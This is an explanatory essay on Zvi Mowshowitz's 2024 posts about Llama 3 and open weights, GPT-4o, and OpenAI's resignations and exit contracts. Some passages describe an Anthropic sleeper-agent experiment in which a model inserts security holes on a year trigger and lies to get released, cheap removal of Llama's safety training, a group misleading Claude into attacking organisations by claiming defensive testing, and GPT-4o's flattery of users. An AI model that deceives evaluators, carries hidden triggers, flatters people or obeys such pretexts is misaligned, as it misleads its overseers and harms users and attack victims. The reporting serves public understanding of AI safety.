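# Zvi Mowshowitz's long posts on AI, April to June 2024

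## The newsletter and the state of AI in spring 2024

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence full time in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He cross-posts it to LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, an online community that formed around the study of clear thinking and began worrying about advanced AI well before most people. Between April and June 2024, besides his weekly news summaries, he published a series of long posts, each on one subject: Meta's Llama 3 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the resignations at OpenAI and the contracts its departing staff had to sign, the forecasts of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

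People inside the companies read him too. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The company had created the team in July 2023 to learn how to control AI smarter than people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked for them at OpenAI, linked to their parting statements in *Openness on OpenAI* and sent readers to Mowshowitz for a summary of the reporting.

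Mowshowitz's background is outside machine learning. It includes mathematics at Columbia, a place in the Magic: The Gathering card game's hall of fame, trading at Jane Street Capital, a healthcare startup, and digests of Covid-19 research during the pandemic, according to *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, a podcast interview that the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours recorded on 1 February 2024. He told the host, Rob Wiblin, that until about a year earlier he had assumed he could do little on AI because he neither builds systems nor studies machine learning.

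His startup, MetaMed, left him with a distinction that helps in reading the posts, between doing a thing and producing a symbol of it for an audience. He explains it in another podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023). MetaMed charged to search the medical literature for treatments that would help particular patients. He came to think that investors would have preferred free reports and a steep graph of user growth. In much of his writing on AI companies, he asks whether a safety commitment or a test score reflects real work or is only a symbol of it.

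### His outlook on existential risk

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Mowshowitz traces his belief that AI poses such a risk to an old debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that a system above a certain level of ability could quickly create more ability, and that the starting conditions would then determine the outcome. He thought almost all possible outcomes would leave no humans alive and nothing that humans value. Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours that he found Yudkowsky "centrally right", though not in every detail or in how confident he was. Nearly all of Mowshowitz's charitable giving had gone to Yudkowsky's institute and a sister organisation.

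Mowshowitz disagreed with Yudkowsky about what could still help. As Mowshowitz described it, Yudkowsky thought humanity was so far behind that only drastic measures, well outside ordinary politics, were worth discussing. Mowshowitz called this untrue. He favoured modest steps: monitoring and eventually regulating the training of the largest models, liability law, better governance inside the companies, and many kinds of technical work, including work that only proves an approach hopeless. He said he would welcome a general pause in AI development, and he thought campaigners should demand one even though he put the chance of it happening within six months at practically zero. He argued that governments in a crisis use blunt measures that somebody has already worked out, as they do with fiscal stimulus, so the mechanism for a pause has to exist before anyone needs it.

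He was harsher about careers. He said it is reasonable to take a safety job at a leading lab if the applicant has checked that the work is real and is ready to quit. But he called it indefensible for anyone who shares his view of the danger to take a job making the models more capable in the hope of gaining influence or credentials. Wiblin answered that advisers whom 80,000 Hours trusts disagree widely on this question, and that some think it insane *not* to take almost any role at a lab. Mowshowitz also ranked Anthropic's safety culture far above its rivals', which is relevant to his later review of an Anthropic model.

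In the interview, Mowshowitz doubted OpenAI's Superalignment plan, which was to use each generation of AI to align the next until an AI could do alignment research (the work of making systems pursue what their makers intend) better than people can. He said that an AI able to do alignment research could equally well do research on making AI more powerful, and that alignment is one of the harder jobs to hand over. Wiblin then listed several ways the plan might fail, and Mowshowitz picked out the one in which the rest of the company overrides the team and leaves it short of resources and time. Three months later, in May, Leike resigned with a very similar complaint. Mowshowitz deserves some credit for the prediction, though he chose it from Wiblin's list and also named a second danger, that the researchers would fool themselves into thinking their methods worked.

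Earlier in the interview he had discussed an experiment that Anthropic had just published. Its researchers trained a model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training barely weakened the habit, because trainers correct a behaviour by supplying examples of it, and they cannot supply examples of a trigger they do not know about. Mowshowitz was more struck by a side test that most commentators did not discuss, in which an evaluator told the model that he would release only models that deny the Moon landing. In one run the model lied in order to get released. In another it told the truth, and wrote in its private notes that a lie would reveal that it was capable of deceiving. The evaluator would not have seen the dishonest motive behind that honest answer.

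### The field in April 2024

Three companies then had models at roughly the same level: OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023 and since updated as GPT-4 Turbo), Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Mowshowitz calls this tier "4-level" and the next one "5-level". Gemini stood out for its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 8,000 for Llama 3. In *How developers are using Gemini 1.5 Pro's 1 million token context window*, Willison mentions using Gemini to index his bookshelf. Most of the public had little experience of the top tier, because the free version of ChatGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5 until GPT-4o arrived in mid-May.

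Nobody outside the labs knew whether the next step would be large. Some researchers expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work, within a few years, while others thought progress was already slowing. Mowshowitz agreed with those who thought GPT-5 would be the best upcoming evidence, but warned against reading much into its absence before 2025.

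Meta had taken a different approach from the three leaders and become the main advocate of open weights, which means releasing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. A release cannot be undone, and it lets others fine-tune the model, or train it further, to add skills or remove safeguards. Meta released two Llama 3 models on 18 April and was still training a third, with more than 400 billion parameters. Mowshowitz thought the first two were harmless, but that the policy would be dangerous if Meta continued it as models grew stronger.

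OpenAI was still dealing with the effects of the previous November, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, supported the firing. Within five days, most of the staff had threatened to leave and Altman had returned, with a largely new board. Willison (2023), a programmer with a widely read blog, thought the best reporting of that week pointed to a deep disagreement inside OpenAI over commercial speed and safety research.

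### How he builds a long post

The weekly posts cover the week's AI news, with a few paragraphs on each item. Mowshowitz gives a subject its own post when it needs more space, though the choice is partly practical. In *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, a June post on Aschenbrenner's firing and a letter from AI company employees, he leaves out the appointment of a retired general to OpenAI's board because it was a separate matter, he had jury duty, and the weekly update could probably cover it.

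Mowshowitz starts a long post with a primary text, such as an announcement, an interview or a resignation statement, which he quotes at length or goes through point by point. He then presents reactions, mostly from Twitter and LessWrong, naming each writer and often replying directly below. *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) follows this structure in full, with ten sections on the departures, five on the exit contracts, and his overall view at the end. He quotes all of Leike's explanation before interpreting it, so readers can check his interpretation against the original.

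This preserves things that a news article would drop. For instance, *GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day* (2024) quotes a user who was 80% sure that OpenAI had faked the model's quick replies by having a smaller, faster model speak the first few words. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI needed the trick. The same user then saw a demonstration that refuted the theory and said so, and the post includes both the guess and the retraction. Few records show better what informed people believed in a given week, including what they got wrong.

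The weaknesses follow from the same habits. Mowshowitz does little reporting of his own, and the facts in the May posts come from journalists at Vox and Bloomberg and from statements by people who had left OpenAI. He also hears mainly from people who are free to post and like doing it. This mattered a great deal in May because many of those who knew most about OpenAI had signed promises not to criticise it, and commentators had to interpret the two words of Leike's first announcement. He also writes quickly, so his posts can miss important facts. Eight days after *Exodus*, he opened *OpenAI: Fallout* (2024) by telling readers that matters were worse than anyone had known.

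Mowshowitz's method of working from public statements is weakest when he judges character. Under *OpenAI: Fallout* on LessWrong, one reader quoted a passage from two months before in which Mowshowitz had written that he liked Altman, and that Altman "strives for what he believes is good". The reader asked for a review of what had gone wrong with Mowshowitz's judgment. Another pointed out that in the next lines Mowshowitz had warned of Altman's skill at deception and said that, by all reports, nobody could trust what Altman said. The first reader replied that earlier posts had been even warmer. Both had a point, because Mowshowitz had given the warning but had also expressed a good opinion of Altman, which rested heavily on how well Altman wrote and talked about the ideas Mowshowitz cares about.

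### How he reviews a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers score their models, and every launch comes with a table of scores. In *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg* (2024), Mowshowitz's rule is to read the scores for context and never trust them. Companies can game them deliberately or by accident. The accidental kind happens through contamination, when the test questions, or text very like them, end up in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3 on an enormous body of text that it had filtered with Llama 2, and Mowshowitz thought contamination was a bigger worry than usual there, although he wondered how unfair it is if a model simply remembers more of everything.

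In February, Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours that many models from outside the leading American labs scored very well on benchmarks because their makers had deliberately trained them to, and that people who tried to use them found almost all of them useless beside the competition. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. He was similarly cautious about Meta's own human tests, in which raters preferred the larger Llama 3 model to its rivals, because Meta had also written the questions.

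He turns next to Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks models by users' blind votes between pairs of answers. Users bring their own questions, which makes the test harder to prepare for. The ranking uses a scale like the one for chess players, on which a model with a lead of *d* points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests. In the GPT-4o post, Mowshowitz quotes William Fedus of OpenAI, who pointed out that the vote comes down to style if both models answer a question perfectly or the user cannot tell which answer is better. Suppose that happens on 80% of questions and those votes split evenly. Even if the better model wins all the rest, it wins only 60% of the time overall, a lead of about 70 points. Mowshowitz replies that people ask harder questions as models improve, but grants that much of what they want to ask is easy.

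Style can also raise a model's rating. A company that tunes its model on users' approval may produce one that tells people what they want to hear. Mowshowitz raised this possibility when GPT-4o did better in the Arena than its benchmark scores would suggest. Later evidence supports this concern. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying that his team found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of Llama 4 that ranked near the top, while the released version, which lacked that tuning, ranked lower.

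Mowshowitz therefore relies on reports from users for his final judgment. He asks for them on Twitter and looks out for private benchmarks, which their owners keep unpublished so that no one can train on them. For Llama 3 he relied almost entirely on other people. He had hardly tried the models on text himself, because he was used to GPT-4-level systems and thought he would have no fair baseline for smaller ones. User reports are noisy, since they come from self-selected enthusiasts who each try different tasks in the first few days. But no company can see these users' questions in advance, and the questions test whether a model is useful, which is what a buyer wants to know.

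### The posts and their dates

*On Not Pulling The Ladder Up Behind You* (2024) is a LessWrong essay by Screwtape, the pen name of an organiser of rationalist meetups, about how to hand projects on to newcomers. It was published on 26 April and sometimes appears in lists of Mowshowitz's posts. His main single-subject posts on AI from these months are listed below. The one on the Model Spec discusses OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

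| Date (2024) | Post | Subject | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg* | Llama 3 and Meta's case for open weights | These models are safe to release, but Meta should say what would make it stop |
| May | *GPT-4o My and Google I/O Day* | GPT-4o and Google's announcements of the same week | GPT-4o is faster, cheaper and easier to use without being much smarter, which is a welcome kind of progress |
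| 20 May | *OpenAI: Exodus* | The resignations and the exit contracts | The two are probably connected, and both reflect badly on OpenAI |
| 28 May | *OpenAI: Fallout* | New evidence on the contracts | For years OpenAI threatened to take back equity that leavers had already earned |
| June | Posts on Aschenbrenner's forecasts | The prediction that AGI is only a few years away | The forecasts deserve serious attention, but a race with China is the wrong response |
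| About 22 June | *On OpenAI's Model Spec* | OpenAI's rules for its models | Publishing such rules is valuable even when they are flawed, and this is a solid first attempt |
| June | Post on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's new model | It is the best model then available |

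## April to mid-May 2024: Llama 3, open weights and GPT-4o

The two finished Llama 3 models, 8B and 70B, have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The third, 405B, has 405 billion. Meta trained the first two on over 15 trillion tokens, according to its announcement, about eight times as much text as it had used for Llama 2. On release day, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Meta's chief executive in *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024), and Mowshowitz devoted the first part of his Llama 3 post to the interview.

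### What Zuckerberg told Patel

Zuckerberg based his commercial argument on Meta's experience with hardware. Meta had published its server designs years earlier, suppliers standardised on them, and the lower prices saved Meta billions of dollars. He expected to spend tens of billions or more on AI, so if outsiders found a way to run Llama 10% more cheaply, the saving alone would be large. He also resented Apple and Google's power to tell Meta what it could put on a phone, and he did not want a few AI companies to gain the same power. His argument depends on the model being infrastructure for Meta's products. He said the calculation would be "trickier" if the model became the product.

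Zuckerberg also made the political argument that AI concentrated in one institution could be as dangerous as AI that everybody has. The owner of a far stronger AI might already know about the security holes that others will find over the next two years, and could then break into almost anything. He wanted good models spread widely so that everyone's defences improve together. Patel asked whether the same reasoning applies to biological weapons. Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure it applies to everything, and suggested leaving some knowledge out of the training data.

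Zuckerberg said he would hold a model back if a "qualitative change" in its abilities made release irresponsible. When Patel asked for an example, Zuckerberg said the test was whether Meta could mitigate a harmful behaviour, and that nobody could list all such behaviours in advance. But Meta can only mitigate harms in the copies it runs. As Patel pointed out, anyone with the weights can undo a mitigation that relies on fine-tuning. Zuckerberg agreed that some people would. Patel then asked for a written policy, like those of other labs, listing concrete findings that would stop a release. Zuckerberg called that a fair point about existential risk but returned to fraud and violence, which he thought needed more attention.

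He doubted that AI would improve suddenly, mainly because of energy. Large data centres then drew 50 to 150 megawatts. He said nobody had built a one-gigawatt centre for training, and that the permits, power plants and transmission lines would take years.

Mowshowitz thought the Zuckerberg interview was great, apart from a stretch on open source that sounded to him like somebody else's speech. He complained that Zuckerberg never said what danger would look like. He suspected that he and Zuckerberg might even agree on which abilities would make a release unwise, and that Zuckerberg just didn't expect models to acquire them. If so, Meta would give up little by writing the threshold down, and Mowshowitz wanted it to do that.

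### How much computing power Llama 3 took

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a rough guide to how capable a model can be. Mowshowitz took his figures from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who estimated it in two ways. The usual rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and training needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For the 70B model, this gives 6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens, or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

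The other method uses chip time. Meta's model card lists 6.4 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for the 70B model. If each chip averaged 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its peak, the total is 6.4 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14, or 9.2 × 10^24 operations. Mowshowitz treated the two results as a range. They would match if the chips had averaged about 270 trillion operations a second, so the gap may only mean that the assumed speed was too high.

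The two estimates of training compute agree better for 405B. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total that Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its 30.8 million chip-hours give 4.4 × 10^25 at the same assumed speed. By the formula, 405B took six times the compute of 70B, which put it in the range of earlier frontier models. Mowshowitz called compute "potential strength" because plenty of companies had used a lot of it and gained little from it.

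### The case against releasing weights

Mowshowitz took Meta's safety documents to mean that safety is a property of each deployment, and that whoever builds a product on Llama adds the safeguards that suit it. He accepted that this could work for Meta's own chatbot, because Meta controls the filters and can fix them. Users had already found prompts that got around some of the chatbot's restrictions, but he did not hold this against Meta, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not prevent it either.

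Anyone who downloads the weights can discard the filters and fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. Mowshowitz assumed that Meta had no plan for this beyond hoping that the model's full abilities were not very dangerous. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), his July post on the largest model, he quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, who said his group could strip the safety training from 70B in minutes for 50 cents. Ladish added that OpenAI can shut down a harmful fine-tuned version of its own model, but Meta cannot do this with Llama.

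Because released weights cannot be recalled, Mowshowitz wanted Meta to test the model as attackers would have it, with its safeguards removed and useful tools attached. When Meta reported in July that 405B gave people "insignificant uplift" towards cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, he believed the conclusion based on what he knew about other models of similar capability. He had little confidence in the tests themselves, because a model's refusals with safeguards in place show nothing about what it would do without them.

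He compared the choice to the one a government faces as a pandemic approaches. It can let the disease spread, suppress it early, or take partial precautions and try to live with it. With Covid-19, he argued, people found both extremes unacceptable, chose the partial course, and did badly. For AI, the equivalent of letting the disease spread is releasing everything and trusting competition to produce a good world. Suppression means stopping the most capable models before anyone publishes them, which would be more practical if Zuckerberg was right that energy is the bottleneck. The partial course is to publish the models and then manage what people do with them.

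The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had proposed something close to that partial course. He suggested making civilisation robust to whatever the released models can do, beginning by securing large stocks of computing power so that a rogue AI, or a person using one, cannot seize them. Mowshowitz liked the proposal as a contribution to the debate but thought it "strictly harder" than preventing release, because governments would need the same control over data centres and would also have to watch for AIs spread across many small machines, perhaps down to personal computers and phones. He did not trust anyone to secure even the data centres.

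This answer depends on prevention being possible. If one country's companies hold back and another's publish models just as strong, everyone needs Critch's defences anyway. Mowshowitz saw that a country cannot easily have one policy at home and another for the world, but he said little in the post about how to get other countries to agree.

He also replied to a style of argument he associated with Nora Belrose, a researcher at the open-model group EleutherAI. The argument is that open weights may make some danger worse, but closing them would not remove the danger, so it is no reason to close them. Mowshowitz thought this was usually backwards, because a partial solution is worth more when nobody has a full one and there is more harm left to prevent. He argued that many ways of exploiting society go unused because people don't think of them or find the details too much trouble to work out.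 An AI that supplies the idea and does the work removes both obstacles. This reply is persuasive about amateurs but much less so about governments, which can pay people to work out the details.

Mowshowitz used Meta's experience to challenge Zuckerberg's hope that good AI would hold bad AI in check. Zuckerberg had told Patel that Meta fights election interference by improving its systems faster than the attackers improve theirs. Mowshowitz argued that giving the attackers the same model removes part of that lead.

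### What happened to the forecasts

Mowshowitz expected nothing alarming from the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, and he was right. He was nearly as relaxed about an open model at GPT-4's level. He put the chance that releasing one would be directly safe at above 99% but below 99.9%, and thought it would be useful to test society's weak points while the damage was still small. He was less confident about Llama 4, which he thought would "probably" be fine. Meta released Llama 4's weights in 2025 without a disaster, so his caution began at least one generation too early.

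Meta released the 405B model in July 2024. Mowshowitz judged it the best open model but weaker than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and expected people to use it mostly for training other models. Zuckerberg published a manifesto with the release, in which he dropped the reservations he had expressed in April. Willison quotes his forecast that most developers would soon "begin to primarily use open source". Zuckerberg also argued that China would steal closed models anyway. Mowshowitz replied that this was an excellent reason to improve security, and quoted the policy researcher Lennart Heim, who pointed out that a thief keeps a stolen model hidden while a release gives it to everyone.

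A year later, Zuckerberg had become more cautious, writing in his letter *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. He still didn't name an ability that would make Meta stop open sourcing its models.

In April Mowshowitz had called China and its companies the obvious winners from an open 400B model, because they could build on it and ignore the licence. He feared that American firms across many industries would have to pay Meta while foreign rivals did not. This part of his argument was weak, because the licence has a threshold of 700 million users, as Interconnects' *Llama 3* notes, and few companies are that large.

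Chinese laboratories now make the best open-weight models, and American companies use them. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called very good, fast and cheap. The Trump administration had already called for leading American open models in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), a remedy closer to Zuckerberg's than to Mowshowitz's.

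So Mowshowitz picked the right winner, though he had imagined Chinese firms building on an American model, not American firms building on Chinese ones. How much Llama helped the Chinese firms is uncertain. Arthur Breitman, whom Mowshowitz quotes in the July post, was sure that China could produce a model like Llama 3.1 by itself. If Breitman was right, Meta could have delayed China's open models by keeping 405B closed, but not prevented them.

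The evidence on misuse is also mixed. In July 2024 Ladish said that most attackers he knew of who used AI had used GPT-4, and that 405B might be the first open model they would prefer. But one of the best-known attacks since then used a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, after telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. The group relied mostly on standard, publicly available hacking tools. This fits Mowshowitz's point about effort, because the techniques already existed and AI made them easier to use. The case also shows that closed weights do not keep attackers out, although Anthropic could ban the accounts.

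The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, argues that closed models can put defenders at a disadvantage. Volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot find all their bugs if the companies leave them out of special access programmes, he says, while attackers with the right connections can. He thinks the serious danger is a leak from a frontier company, and that developers could make open models safer by leaving some branches of science out of their training. Zuckerberg had suggested the same for biology. That would help against biological weapons but would do little against hacking, because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge.

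### GPT-4o and Google's announcements

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, I/O, and the start of the resignations at OpenAI. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code at twice the speed and half the price for developers. It answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person. Earlier voice assistants lost the speaker's tone because they turned speech into text, passed the text to a model and read out the reply. GPT-4o handled text, sound and images in one network.

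Anyone could check GPT-4o's speed and price that week, but its new voice mode and image generation had only been demonstrated, as had Google's Project Astra, an assistant that talks about what a phone's camera sees. Google also announced a two-million-token context window for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a cheap model called Flash, and AI features across Gmail and Search. Mowshowitz found Google's list more comprehensive and OpenAI's text model and voice better. He thought so much of what both companies had shown was "sand" that he declined to name a winner.

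Mowshowitz did credit OpenAI with bringing its new features to users sooner, within a few weeks. This was too generous, since most paying users waited until September 2024 for the voice mode, and image generation arrived in March 2025.

Mowshowitz welcomed GPT-4o but hated its personality. The voice kept praising people, even a student mumbling through an easy geometry problem in a tutoring demonstration. He guessed that OpenAI had kept this because users rewarded it, and the same flattery caused OpenAI serious trouble in 2025. He also reported that the model had become worse at some tasks. One developer ran variations of a prompt 50 times, and GPT-4 Turbo passed every time while GPT-4o failed about 35 times.

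Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the absence of GPT-5 as a sign that progress was slowing. Mowshowitz replied that its continued absence would change his mind very little before September 2024, and substantially only from March 2025. GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, late enough by his timetable to count against fast progress. But his test depended on the name GPT-5, so it missed OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models, which came out in the meantime and were far better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming.

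OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, a move Willison called a "surprise deprecation". Many users had grown attached to the personality that Mowshowitz couldn't stand. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

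## May 2024: the resignations and exit contracts at OpenAI

On 14 May, the day after the GPT-4o launch, Sutskever announced he was leaving OpenAI. He wrote warmly about its leaders and said he was confident they would build AGI that is safe and beneficial. Leike followed within hours, writing "I resigned".

Leike explained his resignation on Twitter three days later. He had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. He and its leaders had long disagreed about the company's priorities and had finally reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put far more effort into preparing for its next models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. His team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Over the years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".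 Mowshowitz read this as a very polite cry of alarm and noticed that Leike never mentioned Altman.

Sources told Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, that safety-minded staff had gradually stopped believing what Altman said. Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's departure had been the last straw for Leike.

Altman thanked Leike, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and soon published a longer reply with Greg Brockman, the company's president. Mowshowitz thought it contained nothing new. He asked GPT-4o to list any new information in the reply, then challenged each item until none was left. But Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, saw in the same reply a shift from theoretical work on controlling later models to testing the models under development. Kahn's reading is better, because OpenAI had just dissolved the team that did the theoretical work.

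### The promise of computing power

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, which still had about 25 people, and moved them to other groups. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities but had no dedicated team.

When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Six people familiar with the team told Kahn it never got anything close to that. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Five of the six said access got worse after the November board dispute, in which Sutskever had voted to fire Altman. Sutskever never came back to work, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. The sixth said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

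The promise was vague, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the fourth year. Mowshowitz dismissed the last reading as nonsense in his post of 28 May. The outcome supports him, since OpenAI broke up the team after ten months and offered no other plan for using the remaining computing power.

In 2026 *The New Yorker* reported the size of the shortfall, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* (2026). Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it was saving better hardware for profitable work.

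These percentages cannot be compared directly with the promise, because OpenAI's total was growing. If the total had tripled since July 2023 (an invented figure), 2% of the new total would equal 6% of the old one and would meet the 5%-a-year reading. But Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, apparently did not use this defence. According to the same article, when Leike complained, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

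### How the exit contracts worked

Also on 17 May, Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, revealed what people had to sign when they left OpenAI. Many employees earned more in profit participation units, OpenAI's form of equity, than in salary. They could sell these units only at sales that the company organised. Piper explained the rest in a series of posts that Mowshowitz reprints along with the text of the clauses:

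1. New employees signed papers that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they did not, OpenAI would cancel their units, including vested ones.
2. A general release normally means a promise not to sue over past events, so even a careful reader would have seen little to worry about.
3. When someone left, OpenAI presented a much longer document under that name. It included a non-disparagement agreement for life, which covered even criticism based on public information. Telling a friend that OpenAI's latest paper was poor could break it.
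4. The leaver also had to keep the agreement itself secret.
5. Even those who signed remained dependent on OpenAI, because it could bar them from the sales and leave them with units they could not turn into money.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit contract, believing that this would cost him equity worth 85% of his family's net worth. He was still bound by ordinary confidentiality about OpenAI's work, but he could talk about the contract, and he talked to Piper. A person close to the company told her they knew of nobody who had refused before him.

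Some people replied that every company does this. Piper looked for others and found only TikTok doing something similar. One man wrote that he too had once had to sign such an agreement, and another asked how he was able to talk about it. Rob Bensinger, whose argument Mowshowitz adopted, wrote that a company building AGI should guard its technical secrets very tightly. But he argued that a contract that lets former staff praise the company and forbids them to criticise it protects no secrets and misleads everyone who listens to them.

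Mowshowitz thought the contracts were probably illegal but that few people would risk finding out. In contract law, each side must normally get something in exchange for its promise. The employees had already earned their equity, so it is hard to say what OpenAI was giving them in return. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, saw that OpenAI's defence made this problem worse. The company now said it would never cancel anyone's vested units. If people could keep their units without signing, they had received nothing for their silence.

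### The apology, the documents and the release

Altman apologised on 18 May. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the clause one of the few things that had embarrassed him as chief executive and wrote, "I did not know this was happening and I should have." He also said the company had been correcting its paperwork for about a month, and he invited worried former employees to contact him.

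Mowshowitz thanked Altman for the apology but did not believe it. He accepted that a chief executive cannot read every legal document, but people he asked told him that lawyers do not include terms this aggressive in a contract unless asked to. He also thought it meant little that OpenAI had never cancelled any equity units, because the threat had worked on everyone before Kokotajlo. He wanted OpenAI to release all its former employees in writing, return Kokotajlo's equity, and guarantee everyone access to future sales.

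Four days after the apology, Vox published a second article based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases Vox reviewed, departing employees had seven days to sign their exit papers, although the papers they signed on joining allowed 60. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed exit agreements, including one on 29 April, well after the company said it had noticed the problem. Business Insider reported that Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handles staff equity. Those papers gave OpenAI sweeping powers to take equity back.

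Altman's signature shows that he approved the power to take equity back, but it doesn't prove he knew managers were using it to make people sign a promise to stay silent. The evidence against Lightcap and the personnel department is stronger, because they signed the papers that departing staff received. Mowshowitz concluded that the executives' claims not to have known until February were highly implausible, which is fair for the executives as a group but less certain for Altman.

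A lawyer who drafts employment agreements contacted Mowshowitz to defend OpenAI. The lawyer thought it was normal for a company to ask for a non-disparagement agreement in return for equity, and thought that people who sign papers without legal advice have themselves to blame. But even the lawyer would not defend the seven-day deadline or the use of a "release of claims" to impose lifelong silence.

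Within days OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. Kokotajlo kept his units. Mowshowitz called this necessary but not enough, because the letter stated OpenAI's intentions without being a new contract. It also did not mention the sales of units, which OpenAI had threatened to exclude people from when they objected to losing their units.

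Mowshowitz also wrote a post that month criticising OpenAI for giving ChatGPT a voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson's after the actress had refused to provide hers. In another, he covered an interview in which Helen Toner, a former board member, explained why the board had fired Altman.

### What silence under contract shows

Mowshowitz argued that the exit contracts removed most of the comfort people could reasonably have taken from former employees' silence. Before Piper's article, those employees had seemed free to say what they liked about a company they knew from the inside, yet very few had accused it of anything.

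A calculation with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular leaver is seriously worried about OpenAI. Contented leavers always stay silent. Worried leavers stay silent 40% of the time if they are free to speak and 95% of the time if a contract binds them. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a silent leaver is worried is

0.5 × *s* / (0.5 × *s* + 0.5),

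where *s* is the chance that a worried person stays silent. For free leavers this gives 0.20/0.70, or 29%, so their silence is quite reassuring. For bound leavers it gives 0.475/0.975, or 49%, and the outsider has learned almost nothing.

The silence of former employees bound by exit contracts is not evidence either way about whether they are worried. Mowshowitz mostly kept to this, writing that the lack of accusations was no longer strong evidence that there was nothing to accuse OpenAI of. He went further when he asked what the company was so keen to hide. A company can want to control its reputation without having a particular secret, and he conceded that many lawyers make every contract as one-sided as they can.

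The same calculation shows why his complaint about the sales was important. If former employees still feared that OpenAI would bar them from the sales, the letter had only partly freed them. Setting *s* to 70%, also an invented number, gives 41%. William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, had answered "no comment" when people on LessWrong asked why he resigned in February. In June he signed a public letter about the dangers of AI and the ways companies keep their staff quiet, so his silence had hidden concern.

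### Counting the departures

Mowshowitz said he was reacting more to the number of safety staff who had left than to the silence. He listed seven departures in six months and compared them with a Superalignment team of about 20, which would be a loss of 35%. This overstates the team's losses. Kokotajlo worked on governance, and Mowshowitz gives no evidence that Ryan Lowe, also on the list, belonged to the team. That leaves five: Sutskever, Leike, Saunders, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. OpenAI had fired the last two, accusing them of leaking. If Kahn is right that about 25 people remained at the end, the five were roughly a sixth of everyone who had been on the team. The loss of both leaders was a better reason for concern than the percentage, which Mowshowitz didn't compare with a normal rate of turnover.

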